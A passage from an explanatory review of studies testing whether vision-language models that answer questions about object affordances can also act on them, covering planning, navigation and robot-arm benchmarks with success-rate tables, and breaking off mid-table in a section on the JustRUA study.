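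Showing a model a picture during the test may help more. In Adak and colleagues' study, the language model FLAN-T5-xxl scored 33% from text alone. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model built on it, scored 39% with photographs that a program had matched to each sentence, and 45% with pictures that an image generator had made from the sentence. None of these pictures showed the actual object in the sentence, so they could only provide information about what such objects usually look like.

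In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) compared 18 vision-language models with 2,043 people on 15 tasks, using previously unpublished photographs of real places. In the three tasks about affordances, people and models listed what someone might do in the scene, told a blind person how to walk through it, and described where they might sit down to rest.

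Many of the 15 tasks have no single right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how similar the models' answers were to people's. They turned each answer into a vector and calculated

distance = (*d* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

where *d* is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's, *L* is the distance between one person's answer and everyone else's for the same photograph, and *U* is roughly the distance between people's answers for different photographs. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to one another. A score of 1 means that the model might as well have described another photograph.

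The models scored about 0.18 worse on affordances than on the average of the other tasks, which included naming objects and describing emotions. Better prompts helped with several other kinds of task but made no clear difference to affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that newer models did better, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. The newest of the 18 models date from 2025.

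The researchers then looked for the cause. The models weren't unusually vague or hesitant about affordances. To test whether they had failed to see the layout, one of the researchers replaced each photograph with a detailed description that included distances. The distance score of six models worsened slightly, from 0.16 to 0.22, while people who got only the description scored 0.11. The models did improve a little, mainly at finding somewhere to sit, when they were told that they were standing where the camera was.

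Rosenberg and colleagues also found that image captions, unlike the instructions on wikiHow, almost never address the reader as "you". They suggest that models may therefore see few examples that connect a scene to someone who could act in it. This is plausible, but the models also train on other text, which contains many instructions.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that pictures and text are not enough for understanding what a scene affords. Their measure can't establish this, because it scores how closely a model's answers match people's, and an answer can differ from those and still be right. A model that suggests sitting on a low wall when most people mention the bench gets a worse score, even if the wall is a good seat. The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's, but this was true for every kind of task, so it doesn't explain why the models scored worst on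 affordances. To find out whether the models were wrong, someone would have to check which of the suggested seats a person could use.

### Which judgements the tests reach

Nearly all of these tests concern general judgements about kinds of objects. The sentences in Text2Afford add some context, but it mostly shows what kind of thing a word refers to, such as a fruit or a logo. The sentence about bangles, for example, doesn't show whether a particular bangle is within reach. AFFORDANCE 20Q comes closer to testing judgements about a particular object, because a player who learns that this blade is soft must give up the usual answer about blades. But the object has no surroundings, so the player never has to consider whether something is in the way.

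Only Rosenberg and colleagues asked for situated judgements, about where a person could sit or walk in a given place, and they didn't score whether the answers were true. A text test could include situated judgements and score their accuracy. For example, a researcher could give a model the sizes of a mug and a gripper, add that the handle is against a wall, and ask where the gripper should take hold. The researcher could then check the answer with a robot. None of the tests discussed here required an executable judgement, since no model had to say where each finger should go or how hard it should press.

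## Whether a model that gives the right answer can carry it out

To find out whether a model can act on its right answers, researchers have to test the same model on both answering and acting. An early comparison used written plans for housework in a simulated home.

### Sensible plans that would not run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Wenlong Huang and three co-authors asked language models to break household tasks down into steps. The models had no training for this. Each prompt contained an example task with its plan, then the name of a new task. The researchers then tried the plans in VirtualHome, a simulator in which a human figure carries out simple commands, such as walking to an object or switching it on.

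The study scored the plans in two ways. Correctness was the share of plans that human judges thought would accomplish the task. Executability was the share that VirtualHome could run from start to finish. For a plan to run, every step had to match one of the simulator's commands and be possible at that point, so the character couldn't take milk from a closed fridge.

| Source of the plans | Correct | Executable |
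|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3, with each step translated | 66% | 73% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 65% | 18% |
| Codex, with each step translated | 55% | 79% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

The judges rated GPT-3's plans slightly above those that people had written, yet hardly any of GPT-3's plans ran. Much of the trouble was wording, since a judge understands "pop the milk back in the fridge" but a simulator with a fixed set of commands can't run it. In the translated versions, a second language model replaced each step with the command closest to it in meaning, and GPT-3 continued from there. This taught GPT-3 nothing about housework but made its plans about nine times as likely to run, so the low score in the first row is poor evidence that it didn't know what to do with a fridge. Correctness fell, probably because the closest command sometimes meant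 something different from the original step.

The two measures also differ because a human judge can imagine any suitable kitchen, while the simulator has a particular one that GPT-3 had no information about. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) describes a planner that took account of the objects in the simulated home. Its executability was 310% higher than an earlier method's, and its correctness was 147% higher, though this study measured correctness from the final state of the home rather than by asking people.

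VirtualHome is much easier for current models. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten recent models 157 planning tasks from several simulators. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from VirtualHome. But formatting errors can still make a good plan fail. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) lists missing brackets among the errors that can make a model's answer invalid in VirtualHome. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test in simulated smart homes, 58% of GPT-5.4's classified errors in the interactive tasks were missing labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40% were commands that lacked a required detail. Some of these omissions may reflect ignorance, such as not knowing which lamp to switch on, but the error counts don't distinguish those from formatting mistakes.

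### Putting events in order

To carry out a plan, a model also has to follow what each step changes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ENACT* with recordings of robots doing 29 household activities in the BEHAVIOR simulator. They kept the frames where something in the scene changed, for example when a fridge door opened or a hand let go of a tomato. From these they generated 8,972 questions, each covering three to ten frames seen from the robot's viewpoint.

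In the forward questions, which make up half the set, the model gets the first frame and an ordered list of the changes, and has to put the remaining shuffled frames in order. In the inverse questions, it gets the frames in order and has to sort the shuffled list of changes. The table shows the share of neighbouring steps that each player got right.

| Player | Forward, 3 frames | Forward, 10 frames | Inverse, 3 frames | Inverse, 10 frames |
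|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 46.9% | 86.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 37.0% | 87.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7% | 20.2% | 73.3% | 28.5% |

Scores might fall on longer questions even if a model understood every single change equally well, because two frames can go in only two orders but nine can go in 362,880. People's scores didn't fall, however. On the forward questions, GPT-5 trailed them by 9 points with three frames and by 48 with ten.

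The forward and inverse questions contain the same kinds of frames and changes, and differ only in which the model has to arrange. Nearly all the models did better at arranging the changes, which are described in words, than the frames. With ten frames, the difference was 8 points for GPT-5 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the form of the answer can affect a score considerably even when the events are of the same kind.

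Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the errors is less informative than it looks. On the inverse questions, 41.8% of GPT-5's errors were changes it had "hallucinated" and 41.8% were changes it had omitted. But the model was only reordering a fixed list, so it couldn't invent or drop anything. Each change it misplaced counts as hallucinated where the model put it and as omitted where it belonged, so the two shares should be about equal whatever caused the mistake.

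ENACT still tests understanding, because the robots had already acted and the models moved nothing. Its results also come from 2025 models, which did worse when the camera's view was unlike a person's. A model that loses track of ten changes would probably struggle to carry out a long task. But a model that is acting gets a new image after each step and can check what changed, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole sequence at once.

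### Finding a sofa and sitting on it

In *HumanCLAW*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and several universities, had nine vision-language models direct a simulated human body. They told each model to find an object, go right up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. For every half-second of movement, the model got the view from the body's eyes and a written record of its recent steps. It then picked one of eight skills, such as walking, turning or sitting, and gave a number for the distance, angle or height.

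A trained motion generator turned each of the model's choices into full-body movement. The body couldn't lose its balance, but walls stopped it and it could knock things over. In a separate check, the generator produced on average 97% of the commanded walking distance and 99% of the commanded turning angle. So if the body ended up in the wrong place, the model's choice was usually the cause.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it and stopped | Sat on it |
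|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

The first two columns cover all 1,218 episodes, which took place in 41 simulated houses. Only 597 of them required sitting, so Gemini-3.1's 16.8% means about 100 successes. The target came into the model's view in 69.9% of episodes and it reported seeing the target in 64.9%, or about 93% of the episodes where it could have, so its trouble was not in recognising furniture.

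Across the nine models, the body reached a seat and stopped there in 726 episodes, but 513 of those episodes failed. In 58% of these failures, the model gave the command to sit where there was nothing to sit on.

Strict scoring explains only part of the gap. The body had to stop within 20 cm of the target. With a limit of one metre, Gemini-3.1 would have reached it 52.5% of the time. Counting every episode in which the body touched the seat while sitting, even if it later moved off, would raise the last figure from 16.8% to 21.4%.

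The models that sat in the wrong place had made an error of judgement, though it looks like a failure to act on knowledge. They correctly judged that there was a sofa in the room but wrongly judged that it was directly behind them, which is harder to tell. They also had no sense of touch and no information about the position of their limbs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have lacked this information rather than the ability to use it.

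One experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to a causal test of supplying a judgement while keeping everything else fixed. Before the body performs certain skills, a short separate prompt asks about the current view, for instance whether the way ahead is clear or whether the seat would be directly behind the body after a turn. If the check fails, another skill replaces the proposed one. When Li and colleagues removed these checks in 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, the rate of finding objects fell only from 58% to 51%, but the rate of reaching them fell from 27% to 2% and the rate of sitting from 18.9% to zero.

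This suggests that a model can answer a question about its position when prompted and still act as if it had not considered the question. The checks also kept the model from giving up early. Episodes averaged 78.5 steps with them and 47.5 without, so some of the benefit may have come from the model trying for longer.

### Ten models on questions and on tasks

Huang and colleagues included newer models in their October 2026 comparison and tested each model on both fixed questions and tasks. One set of questions was about spatial relations, such as which of two objects is nearer. Another required the model to outline the part of a picture where an action should take place, such as the part of a tool that cuts. The score for an outline is the area it shares with the correct region divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect outline scores 1.

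| Model | Spatial questions | Outlining the right part | Planning tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 0.379 | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 0.441 | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 0.397 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 0.307 | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-1017 | 51.6% | 0.249 | 31.2% | 20.9% |

Qwen-Max did almost as well as Astra on the spatial questions, but completed less than half as many planning tasks and less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. In this comparison, answers to spatial questions would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a robot.

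Models' scores for outlining the right part of an object tracked their success at manipulation more closely than their scores on the spatial questions did. Across all ten models, the rank correlation with manipulation success is 0.81 for outlining and 0.50 for the spatial questions, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. This makes sense, because a robot has to touch an object somewhere. But with only ten models, much of the difference comes from Qwen-Max. A correlation also can't show that one skill helps the other.

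The questions and the tasks involved different objects, so the scores can't show whether a model that outlined the handle of a particular drawer could then open that drawer. How often models received new observations and how long they could continue also varied between batches of manipulation tests, so small differences between models are unreliable.

### More than 2,000 trials with Astra

A study of a single model can vary the tasks more systematically. In October 2026, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reported more than 2,000 trials in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly through a set of tools called GPT-GEAR. The tools let Astra look at current or earlier images, consult a demonstration and move each gripper by a chosen distance and angle. In simulation, Astra could also check whether the task was complete. This was valuable because models in HumanCLAW often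 failed to notice that they had arrived.

The researchers first varied what information Astra received. On four hard tasks, it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with ordinary images, 60% when it also had the cameras' positions and optical settings, and 67.5% with a map of the exact distance to every visible surface. In three example tasks, its own distance estimates were off by about 2 to 4 cm on average, which is accurate enough to approach a mug but not to grip its rim.

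Touch made a larger difference. On five tasks that depended on contact, such as inserting a plug, Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with images alone. Adding pictures from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and giving the measured forces as written numbers raised it to 50%. Astra did much better with the numbers even though they came from the same contacts as the pictures.

In a third experiment, the researchers supplied demonstrations to test in-context learning, in which a model improves by using material in its input while its weights stay the same. They ran 50 attempts under each condition. Astra succeeded 64% of the time both without help and with frames from a video of the task. Written steps raised this to 78%, and steps, frames and the recorded movements together raised it to 86%. So Astra could carry out some tasks once it had the right plan, even when it had failed to work out that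 plan itself. For example, when putting a mug in a microwave, it kept trying to grasp the mug from above, with the microwave's door in the way, until it had a record of a workable approach.

The main evaluation covered 164 tasks from five simulated benchmarks. Astra had demonstrations throughout. The study still calls these results zero-shot, a term that usually means attempting a task without demonstrations or training on it.

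| Benchmark | Main demand | Astra | Best trained policy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Household tasks in altered scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Using two arms | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | Touch and insertion | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | A wide mixture | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Robot hands with fingers | 19.0% | 60.5% |

Astra was close to the best trained policy or ahead of it on every benchmark that used grippers, but far behind on the one that used hands. It was also slow, averaging almost 8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus and 28 on RoboDojo.

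To look for a pattern, the researchers labelled each task with one or more of six demands.

| Demand | Astra's success rate |
|---|---|
| Understanding the task (symbols, rules, spatial descriptions) | 73.5% |
| Coping with new objects or scenes | 59.2% |
| Remembering earlier events | 56.7% |
| Precision | 36.2% |
| Complex motion, such as pouring or turning a key | 34.6% |
| Long sequences of steps | 33.0% |

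They concluded that Astra is better at working out what to do than at doing it, but the table exaggerates the difference because the benchmarks contribute unequally to its rows. Nearly half the precision attempts used the robot hands of RoboCasa GR1, on which Astra did badly at everything, while none of the attempts in the first row used them. On each of the other four benchmarks, Astra scored 14 to 29 points higher on tasks labelled for understanding than on those labelled for precision. The average gap was 21 points, compared with 37 in the table.

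That is still a substantial gap, and it appears in all four benchmarks. But Astra also had to move objects in the "understanding" tasks. If it solved an equation but then dropped the block with the answer on it, the attempt counted as a failure. The 73.5% therefore doesn't measure understanding separately from movement, and Astra probably understood more of those tasks than it completed.

### Simple instructions and difficult movements

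The researchers built another benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose tasks are designed to be easy to understand but to require difficult movements. It has nine kinds of task, each in four versions, all with familiar objects. The table shows how many of the four versions Astra completed zero-shot and with demonstrations.

| Task | Zero-shot | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a long bar through a narrow opening | 0 | 1 |
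| Stand a book upright in a narrow slot | 0 | 2 |
| Put a bottle in a rack with its cap facing the opening | 2 | 3 |
| Push a plate around obstacles while keeping it flat | 0 | 1 |
| Put a book in a drawer | 0 | 1 |
| Put a mug in a box with its handle facing a set way, then close the door | 0 | 3 |
| Do the same with two mugs | 0 | 4 |
| Move a mango without knocking over a vase | 2 | 3 |
| Put a package in a drawer and close it | 0 | 0 |
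| **Total out of 36** | **4 (11.1%)** | **18 (50%)** |

With so few attempts, the true zero-shot rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. Astra also did better with two mugs than with one, so any single row is weak evidence. The 11.1% is not directly comparable with Astra's 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which uses similar objects, because Astra had demonstrations for LIBERO-Plus. The like-for-like figure is 50%, which still leaves a large drop for tasks that are no harder to understand.

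The task with the bar shows where understanding and motion can separate. In words, the solution is to point the end of the bar at the opening and keep it pointing that way while moving it through. Suppose the bar is 20 cm long and 3 cm thick, and the opening is 8 cm wide. If the bar is at an angle *θ* to the direction of travel, the width it needs is

20 sin *θ* + 3 cos *θ* centimetres.

At 30° that is 12.6 cm, which is far too wide. The bar fits only if it stays within about 15° of straight, and even then it has to be nearly centred. If the gripper holds the bar in the middle, a correction of 10° also swings each end about 1.7 cm sideways, so a turn that fixes the angle can push the bar into the side of the opening. The model has to keep choosing the turn and the sideways movement together until the whole bar is through.

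In the failed attempt that the study describes, Astra approached the bar, gripped it and carried it to the opening, where it got stuck and never went through. Astra had chosen the right object, a workable grip and the right destination. But it lacked a path along which the bar would fit at every moment, and an executable judgement includes such a path. The attempt doesn't prove that Astra could have put the solution into words, since that would have required asking it beforehand how the bar should pass through.

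Other failures happened at an earlier stage. In one LIBERO-Plus task, Astra had to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked its way to the bowl. Both steps were right in general, but Astra had missed that the open drawer would be in the way in this scene.

The trials on a physical two-armed robot included both kinds of failure. Astra attempted five tasks five times each, first zero-shot and then with one demonstration of a similar task.

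| Task on the physical robot | Zero-shot | With one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block and put it down elsewhere | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango next to a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Empty a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Total** | **10 of 25** | **20 of 25** |

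The mango was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise, so the gripper had to close across the mango's width, and the peach blocked a straight descent. Astra sometimes tried to grasp the mango lengthwise and at other times lowered the arm into the peach. In the block task, it once gripped the block well but then turned the wrist to the joint's limit and could not place the block.

When emptying the cup, however, Astra sometimes kept trying to pick out objects that the gripper couldn't reach instead of tipping the cup. It had the motor skill, since it could pour after seeing a demonstration. It had missed that a cup can be emptied by tipping it, which texts about cups would mention. In one later attempt it tipped two objects out at once, which the demonstration hadn't shown, so it wasn't merely copying.

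### Comparisons that keep the task the same

A fair comparison between answering and acting should keep the model, the objects and the available information the same. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) show that the form of the output may then matter little. They had Google's Gemini Flash models navigate simulated buildings and mark objects in videos and 3D scenes. In one task the model had to find the part to touch, such as a drawer handle, for a given action. The models either typed commands or clicked on a screen, with the same inputs and operations available both ways. The scores for the two methods differed by at most four points in each of four sets of tasks, and clicking scored higher in two.

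By this standard, the fairest experiments are those that add or remove one piece of help, such as the written steps in the GPT-GEAR study and the removal of HumanCLAW's checks. In both, the model still had to do the same thing with the same body. ENACT's forward and inverse questions are also a fair pair, but neither involves acting. The comparison in VirtualHome was less fair, because the judges accepted any wording and the simulator did not. HumanCLAW compares naming a sofa with sitting on it in the same episodes, but these require different knowledge as well as different outputs. In Astra, the tasks differ entirely between the six categories.

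A model can also complete a task but answer questions about it incorrectly. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) describes two simulated tasks that GPT-5.5 completed, in 7 and 60 actions, before answering some questions about the same episodes incorrectly. Two episodes are very few, but they show that a poor score on questions doesn't always mean a model will fail at the task.

RoboCurve's bowl test comes closest to a fair comparison for handling. The nine models used the same arms and all chose the right grip, but only some could carry it out reliably. Because no model chose the wrong grip, the test can't show how much worse a model would have done with one.

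## Whether failures come from knowledge, perception or motor control

When a gripper closes on empty air beside a mug, the model may have chosen a grip that could never work, misjudged where the mug was, or known where to go but sent the arm somewhere else. In RoboCurve's bowl test, all nine models chose the right grip, which rules out the first cause for that task. To separate the causes more generally, researchers keep the model and the task fixed and change one link between the model and the robot, such as the images the model receives or the kind of command it gives. If the success rate then rises sharply, that link was probably limiting the model's performance.

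### How to read a change in success

Suppose a model must locate an object, grip it and put it in the right place, and that its chances of doing so are 20%, 50% and 60% respectively. If the steps are independent, it succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6% of the time. An aid that made locating certain would raise this to 30%, while perfect gripping would raise it only to 12% and perfect placing to 10%. Fixing the least reliable step therefore helps most. A small gain from fixing a step doesn't mean that the step was reliable, since the other steps may still cause most attempts to fail.

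An aid that makes no difference is harder to interpret. If a model does no better with a picture showing distances, it may already judge distances well, or it may be unable to read them from the picture. Gains can be ambiguous too, because an aid can help with a task without improving perception, as a magnet helps people find a dropped screw without helping them see it.

### Anthropic's robots and control interfaces

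Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026) is the broadest study of this kind. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on several robot bodies. Six of the models were Claude models, all of which predate GPT-6 Astra.

| Robot | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum, hopping leg and pinball flippers | Balance, hop forward, keep a ball in the air | Newer models did better, mainly after their first attempt |
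| Simulated Go2, a four-legged robot | Stand up, balance, walk | The best models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Simulated G1, a humanoid | Stand up, balance | No model ever stood it up |
| Simulated Go2 with a trained walking policy | Eleven navigation tasks | Best average score 54 out of 100 |
| Simulated Franka Panda arm | Forty kitchen tasks | Models completed 0% to 5.5% under direct control |

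Depending on the robot, a model could choose each force or movement itself, write a controller in Python, or steer a trained policy. It could also train its own policy by writing the reward and training schedule and running reinforcement learning for up to four hours.

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between commands when a model was balancing something, so slow answers can't explain those failures. They did not pause it for the arm, which is bolted to a table and can wait for its next command without falling over. The plates also stay where they are while it waits.

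Some of the clearest evidence comes from comparing two interfaces on the same robot. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote balancing programs for the Go2 that were about as good as those of the best Claude models, but did far worse when they had to command the motors step by step. A model that can write a working controller has usable knowledge of how the robot balances, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for its failure with the motors. Berman and colleagues also invented a game with pinball flippers so that no model could have seen it before. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for this game, although it had done relatively poorly through the other interfaces.

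For the arm, Berman and colleagues adapted 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove, and gave each model five attempts at each. After every end-effector movement, the model received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but it made more mistakes and completed fewer tasks.

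### A cursor that reports distance

Berman and colleagues then gave the models three visual aids for ten of the kitchen tasks. One was a depth map, in which colour stands for distance. Another outlined and labelled each object. The third was a cursor, a small red X that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to find which object was at that point and how far away it was.

Depth maps and labelled outlines made almost no difference, but the cursor helped every model a lot. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%, or from about 3 in 50 attempts to 16 in 50, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

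The labels should have helped if the models had been failing because they couldn't tell the plate from the bowl. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a September test that scores finding the target separately from handling it, also suggests that recognition was rarely the problem. Claude Opus 5 identified every target in the tasks designed to test perception but completed only 80% of them. It completed none of the hard short tasks, and Astra completed 40%.

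Distance matters because a point in an image fixes only a direction. An object's sideways position depends on how far away it is:

sideways offset = distance × (pixels from the centre of the image) / (focal length in pixels)

An object that appears 100 pixels right of centre in a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels is 10 cm to the right if it is 30 cm away, but 8 cm to the right if it is 24 cm away. A model that misjudges the distance by 6 cm therefore also aims 2 cm to one side, which is enough to miss a mug's handle.

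The cursor's success indicates that distance was a problem, so the depth maps probably failed because the models couldn't turn colours into useful numbers. By the arithmetic above, if the cursor ensured that Mythos Preview located objects correctly, the model had located them well enough in only about 6/32, or 19%, of attempts without it. If the cursor helped only partly, the figure was lower.

But the cursor also made the task simpler, because a model can put the X on the plate, read the distance and move the gripper that far without working out the layout of the scene. The cursor also reported an object's name and distance together, in words, and let the model choose when to measure. To find out which of these mattered, researchers could test one cursor that gives only names and another that gives only distances.

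In another test, the models received scene descriptions written by Gemini 3.1 instead of images. Older Claude models got further with the descriptions, so part of their difficulty had been reading the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's performance dropped more, even though a Gemini model had written the descriptions. For these newer models, the images must have contained something useful that the descriptions left out. Descriptions can also help by leaving out clutter, so the older models' gain doesn't come only from better information.

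### A compass for the walking robot

In the navigation tasks, a trained policy kept the Go2 walking while the model chose its speed and direction from the forward camera's view. The most useful aid was a compass, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, which improved every model's score. A depth overlay and a crosshair in the middle of the image helped little.

Replacing the forward view with a camera behind and above the robot lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. Whether an aid appears to work can therefore depend on the model tested. The new view helped most in tasks where the model had to keep track of its own position.

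The walking policy handled motor control throughout, so the remaining failures had other causes. Results with the compass suggest that orientation was one of them, although the compass also does some of the model's work, since the model no longer has to infer from two images how far it has turned. In one task, invisible walls blocked the direct route to a visible goal, so knowing which way it faced didn't help a model that failed to look for another route. Opus 4.7 scored only 3% on this task, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.7 was much better at correcting an incomplete turn.

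Berman and colleagues also tested models on a physical Go2 robot, but with too few runs to give success rates. Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin, reasoned that it was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair, and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. The man in Gibson's book made much the same mistake. Both models knew that robots can't walk through bins and doors, but they misjudged where the obstacle or the target was.

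### More reasoning and less memory

More time to reason should help a model that has the information it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it. For the Claude models, extra reasoning made no major difference to handling objects, and across all the models it seemed to do more harm than good. The clearest exception was navigation, where Mythos Preview's score ranged from 40.2 at a low reasoning setting to 54.1 at the highest. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 with no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or the highest setting. This fits the cursor result, since a model without a good measurement of distance can't make up for that by reasoning longer.

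That finding no longer holds for the newest models. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) reports an October test on ten longer LIBERO tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 generally succeeded more often at higher reasoning settings, while Claude Opus 5 got worse at the highest one. Perhaps newer models extract enough information from the images for reasoning to help, but the test doesn't establish this.

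Berman and colleagues also tested whether the models depended on a long memory of each attempt. They kept the first ten exchanges, which contain the basic conventions, and the latest six or twelve, and deleted everything in between. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some weaker models improved, possibly because the old material had been confusing them. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain most of the failures at kitchen tasks. It may matter more in navigation, where a robot must find its way back to places it can no longer see.

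The models learned from recent failures. In the balancing and pinball tasks, the newer Claude models mostly started no better than the older ones but improved much more on later attempts. In a test where a model had to plan a whole walk down an L-shaped corridor from a map, Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs.

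### Letting a trained policy move the arm

Berman and colleagues took most of the motor control away from the language models by adding MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. On the 40 familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, though all the language models did far better than under direct control. If the language models had lacked only motor control, the pairs should have done at least as well as MolmoAct.

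Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor here than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often. Berman and colleagues then tried three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. GPT-5.4 and the oldest Claude models kept following its proposals fairly closely, though these were now bad, while Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed them much less. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the new tasks. Each model had only 36 attempts, but any success had to depend on something the language model contributed. Even when MolmoAct proposes the movements, the language model still has to recognise which ones are good.

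Results also depend heavily on how the policy and the model divide the work. *Harness VLA* (2026) lets a language model use trained policies as building blocks, guided by a memory. Opus 4.7 had completed at most 5.5% of Anthropic's kitchen tasks directly, but with this system it succeeded in 82.4% of attempts at the related LIBERO-Pro tasks. Both the tasks and the help the model received differed, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the policies added.

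*Harness VLA* also reports the reverse experiment, which keeps the policies the same and changes the language model. The table gives success rates on household tasks from RoboCasa365.

| Language model | Single skills, familiar | Combined skills, familiar | Combined skills, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 61.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% |

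Astra had no advantage on familiar tasks, but succeeded about three times as often as the other two models on new combinations. Since all three models could call the same policies, its lead on the new combinations probably comes from better decisions about what to do and when.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* suggests that choosing the right step isn't always enough to complete a task. On RoboDojo, the policy π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9% of attempts. When Astra chose each subgoal and π0.5 made all the movements, the rate was 5.8%. It rose to 23.6% when Astra could also change or reject individual movements. Astra alone succeeded in 15.6% of attempts, so it contributed much more than a list of steps.

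### Joint angles or gripper positions

The same report, published in October, varied the form of Astra's commands. A simple arm shows why this should matter. If it has two 30 cm segments, with the upper one rising from the shoulder at 60° and the lower one pointing straight ahead, moving the gripper 3 cm down requires turning the elbow about 5° and the shoulder almost not at all. Moving it 3 cm forward requires turning the shoulder about 7° and the elbow about 11°. These angles change with the starting position, and a real arm has six or seven joints.

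When a model controls a robot through joint-angle commands, it has to work out the angles itself instead of leaving them to software, and its knowledge of mugs won't help it do that.

Astra's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 15.56% with end-effector positions to 9.72% with joint angles, but the drop could be partly due to chance, because each of the 42 tasks had only three attempts per condition. Most of the drop came from the tasks that test generalisation, where success fell from 22.2% to 5.6%, while success on memory tasks was the same with both formats. Astra also used fewer than half as many tokens with joint angles, which may mean it looked and corrected less often.

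On BEHAVIOR, Astra used a wheeled robot with two arms to attempt each of 100 household tasks, once with joint commands and once with end-effector positions for the arms. It completed 1% of the tasks with joint commands and 37% with end-effector positions, a difference too large to be chance. So at least 36 of its 99 failures with joint commands can't have been caused by a lack of knowledge about the objects.

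Astra had studied demonstrations of the tasks beforehand, and the researchers converted these to end-effector positions too. The new format may therefore have made the demonstrations easier to learn from, as well as the commands easier to give.

No single format is best in every test. Commands such as "left 3 cm" did slightly better than target positions in the October report. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *JustRUA*. When Astra had to give each target as an offset from the arm's current pose, its score fell from 38.0 to 33.9, and the number of times the arm hit objects in 42 attempts rose from 7 to 20. They suggest that Astra did worse because every other coordinate it received was measured from a fixed point in the room, so each offset required an extra subtraction.

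### Repairing Astra's connection step by step

Berman and colleagues' success rates for direct control are now out of date. By October, Astra had completed 786 of 800 attempts on LIBERO-Pro with direct control, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. But Astra had notes from earlier exploration of the tasks, and its software could convert any point in an image into a position in the room, much as Anthropic's cursor did, so the result is poor evidence that newer models no longer need such help.

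*JustRUA*, from November, is the most careful application of the method to Astra. Wang and colleagues started with the standard software for connecting Astra to RoboDojo's simulated arms, changed one part at a time, and kept the changes that helped. They scored each version on the same 111 attempts, with partial credit. They also had a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watch videos of 42 of the attempts and count events such as grasps that closed on nothing.

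| Version, each added to the one above | Score out of 100 | Empty grasps in 42 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 29.7 | – |
| Astra keeps every image from the attempt | 34.7 | – |
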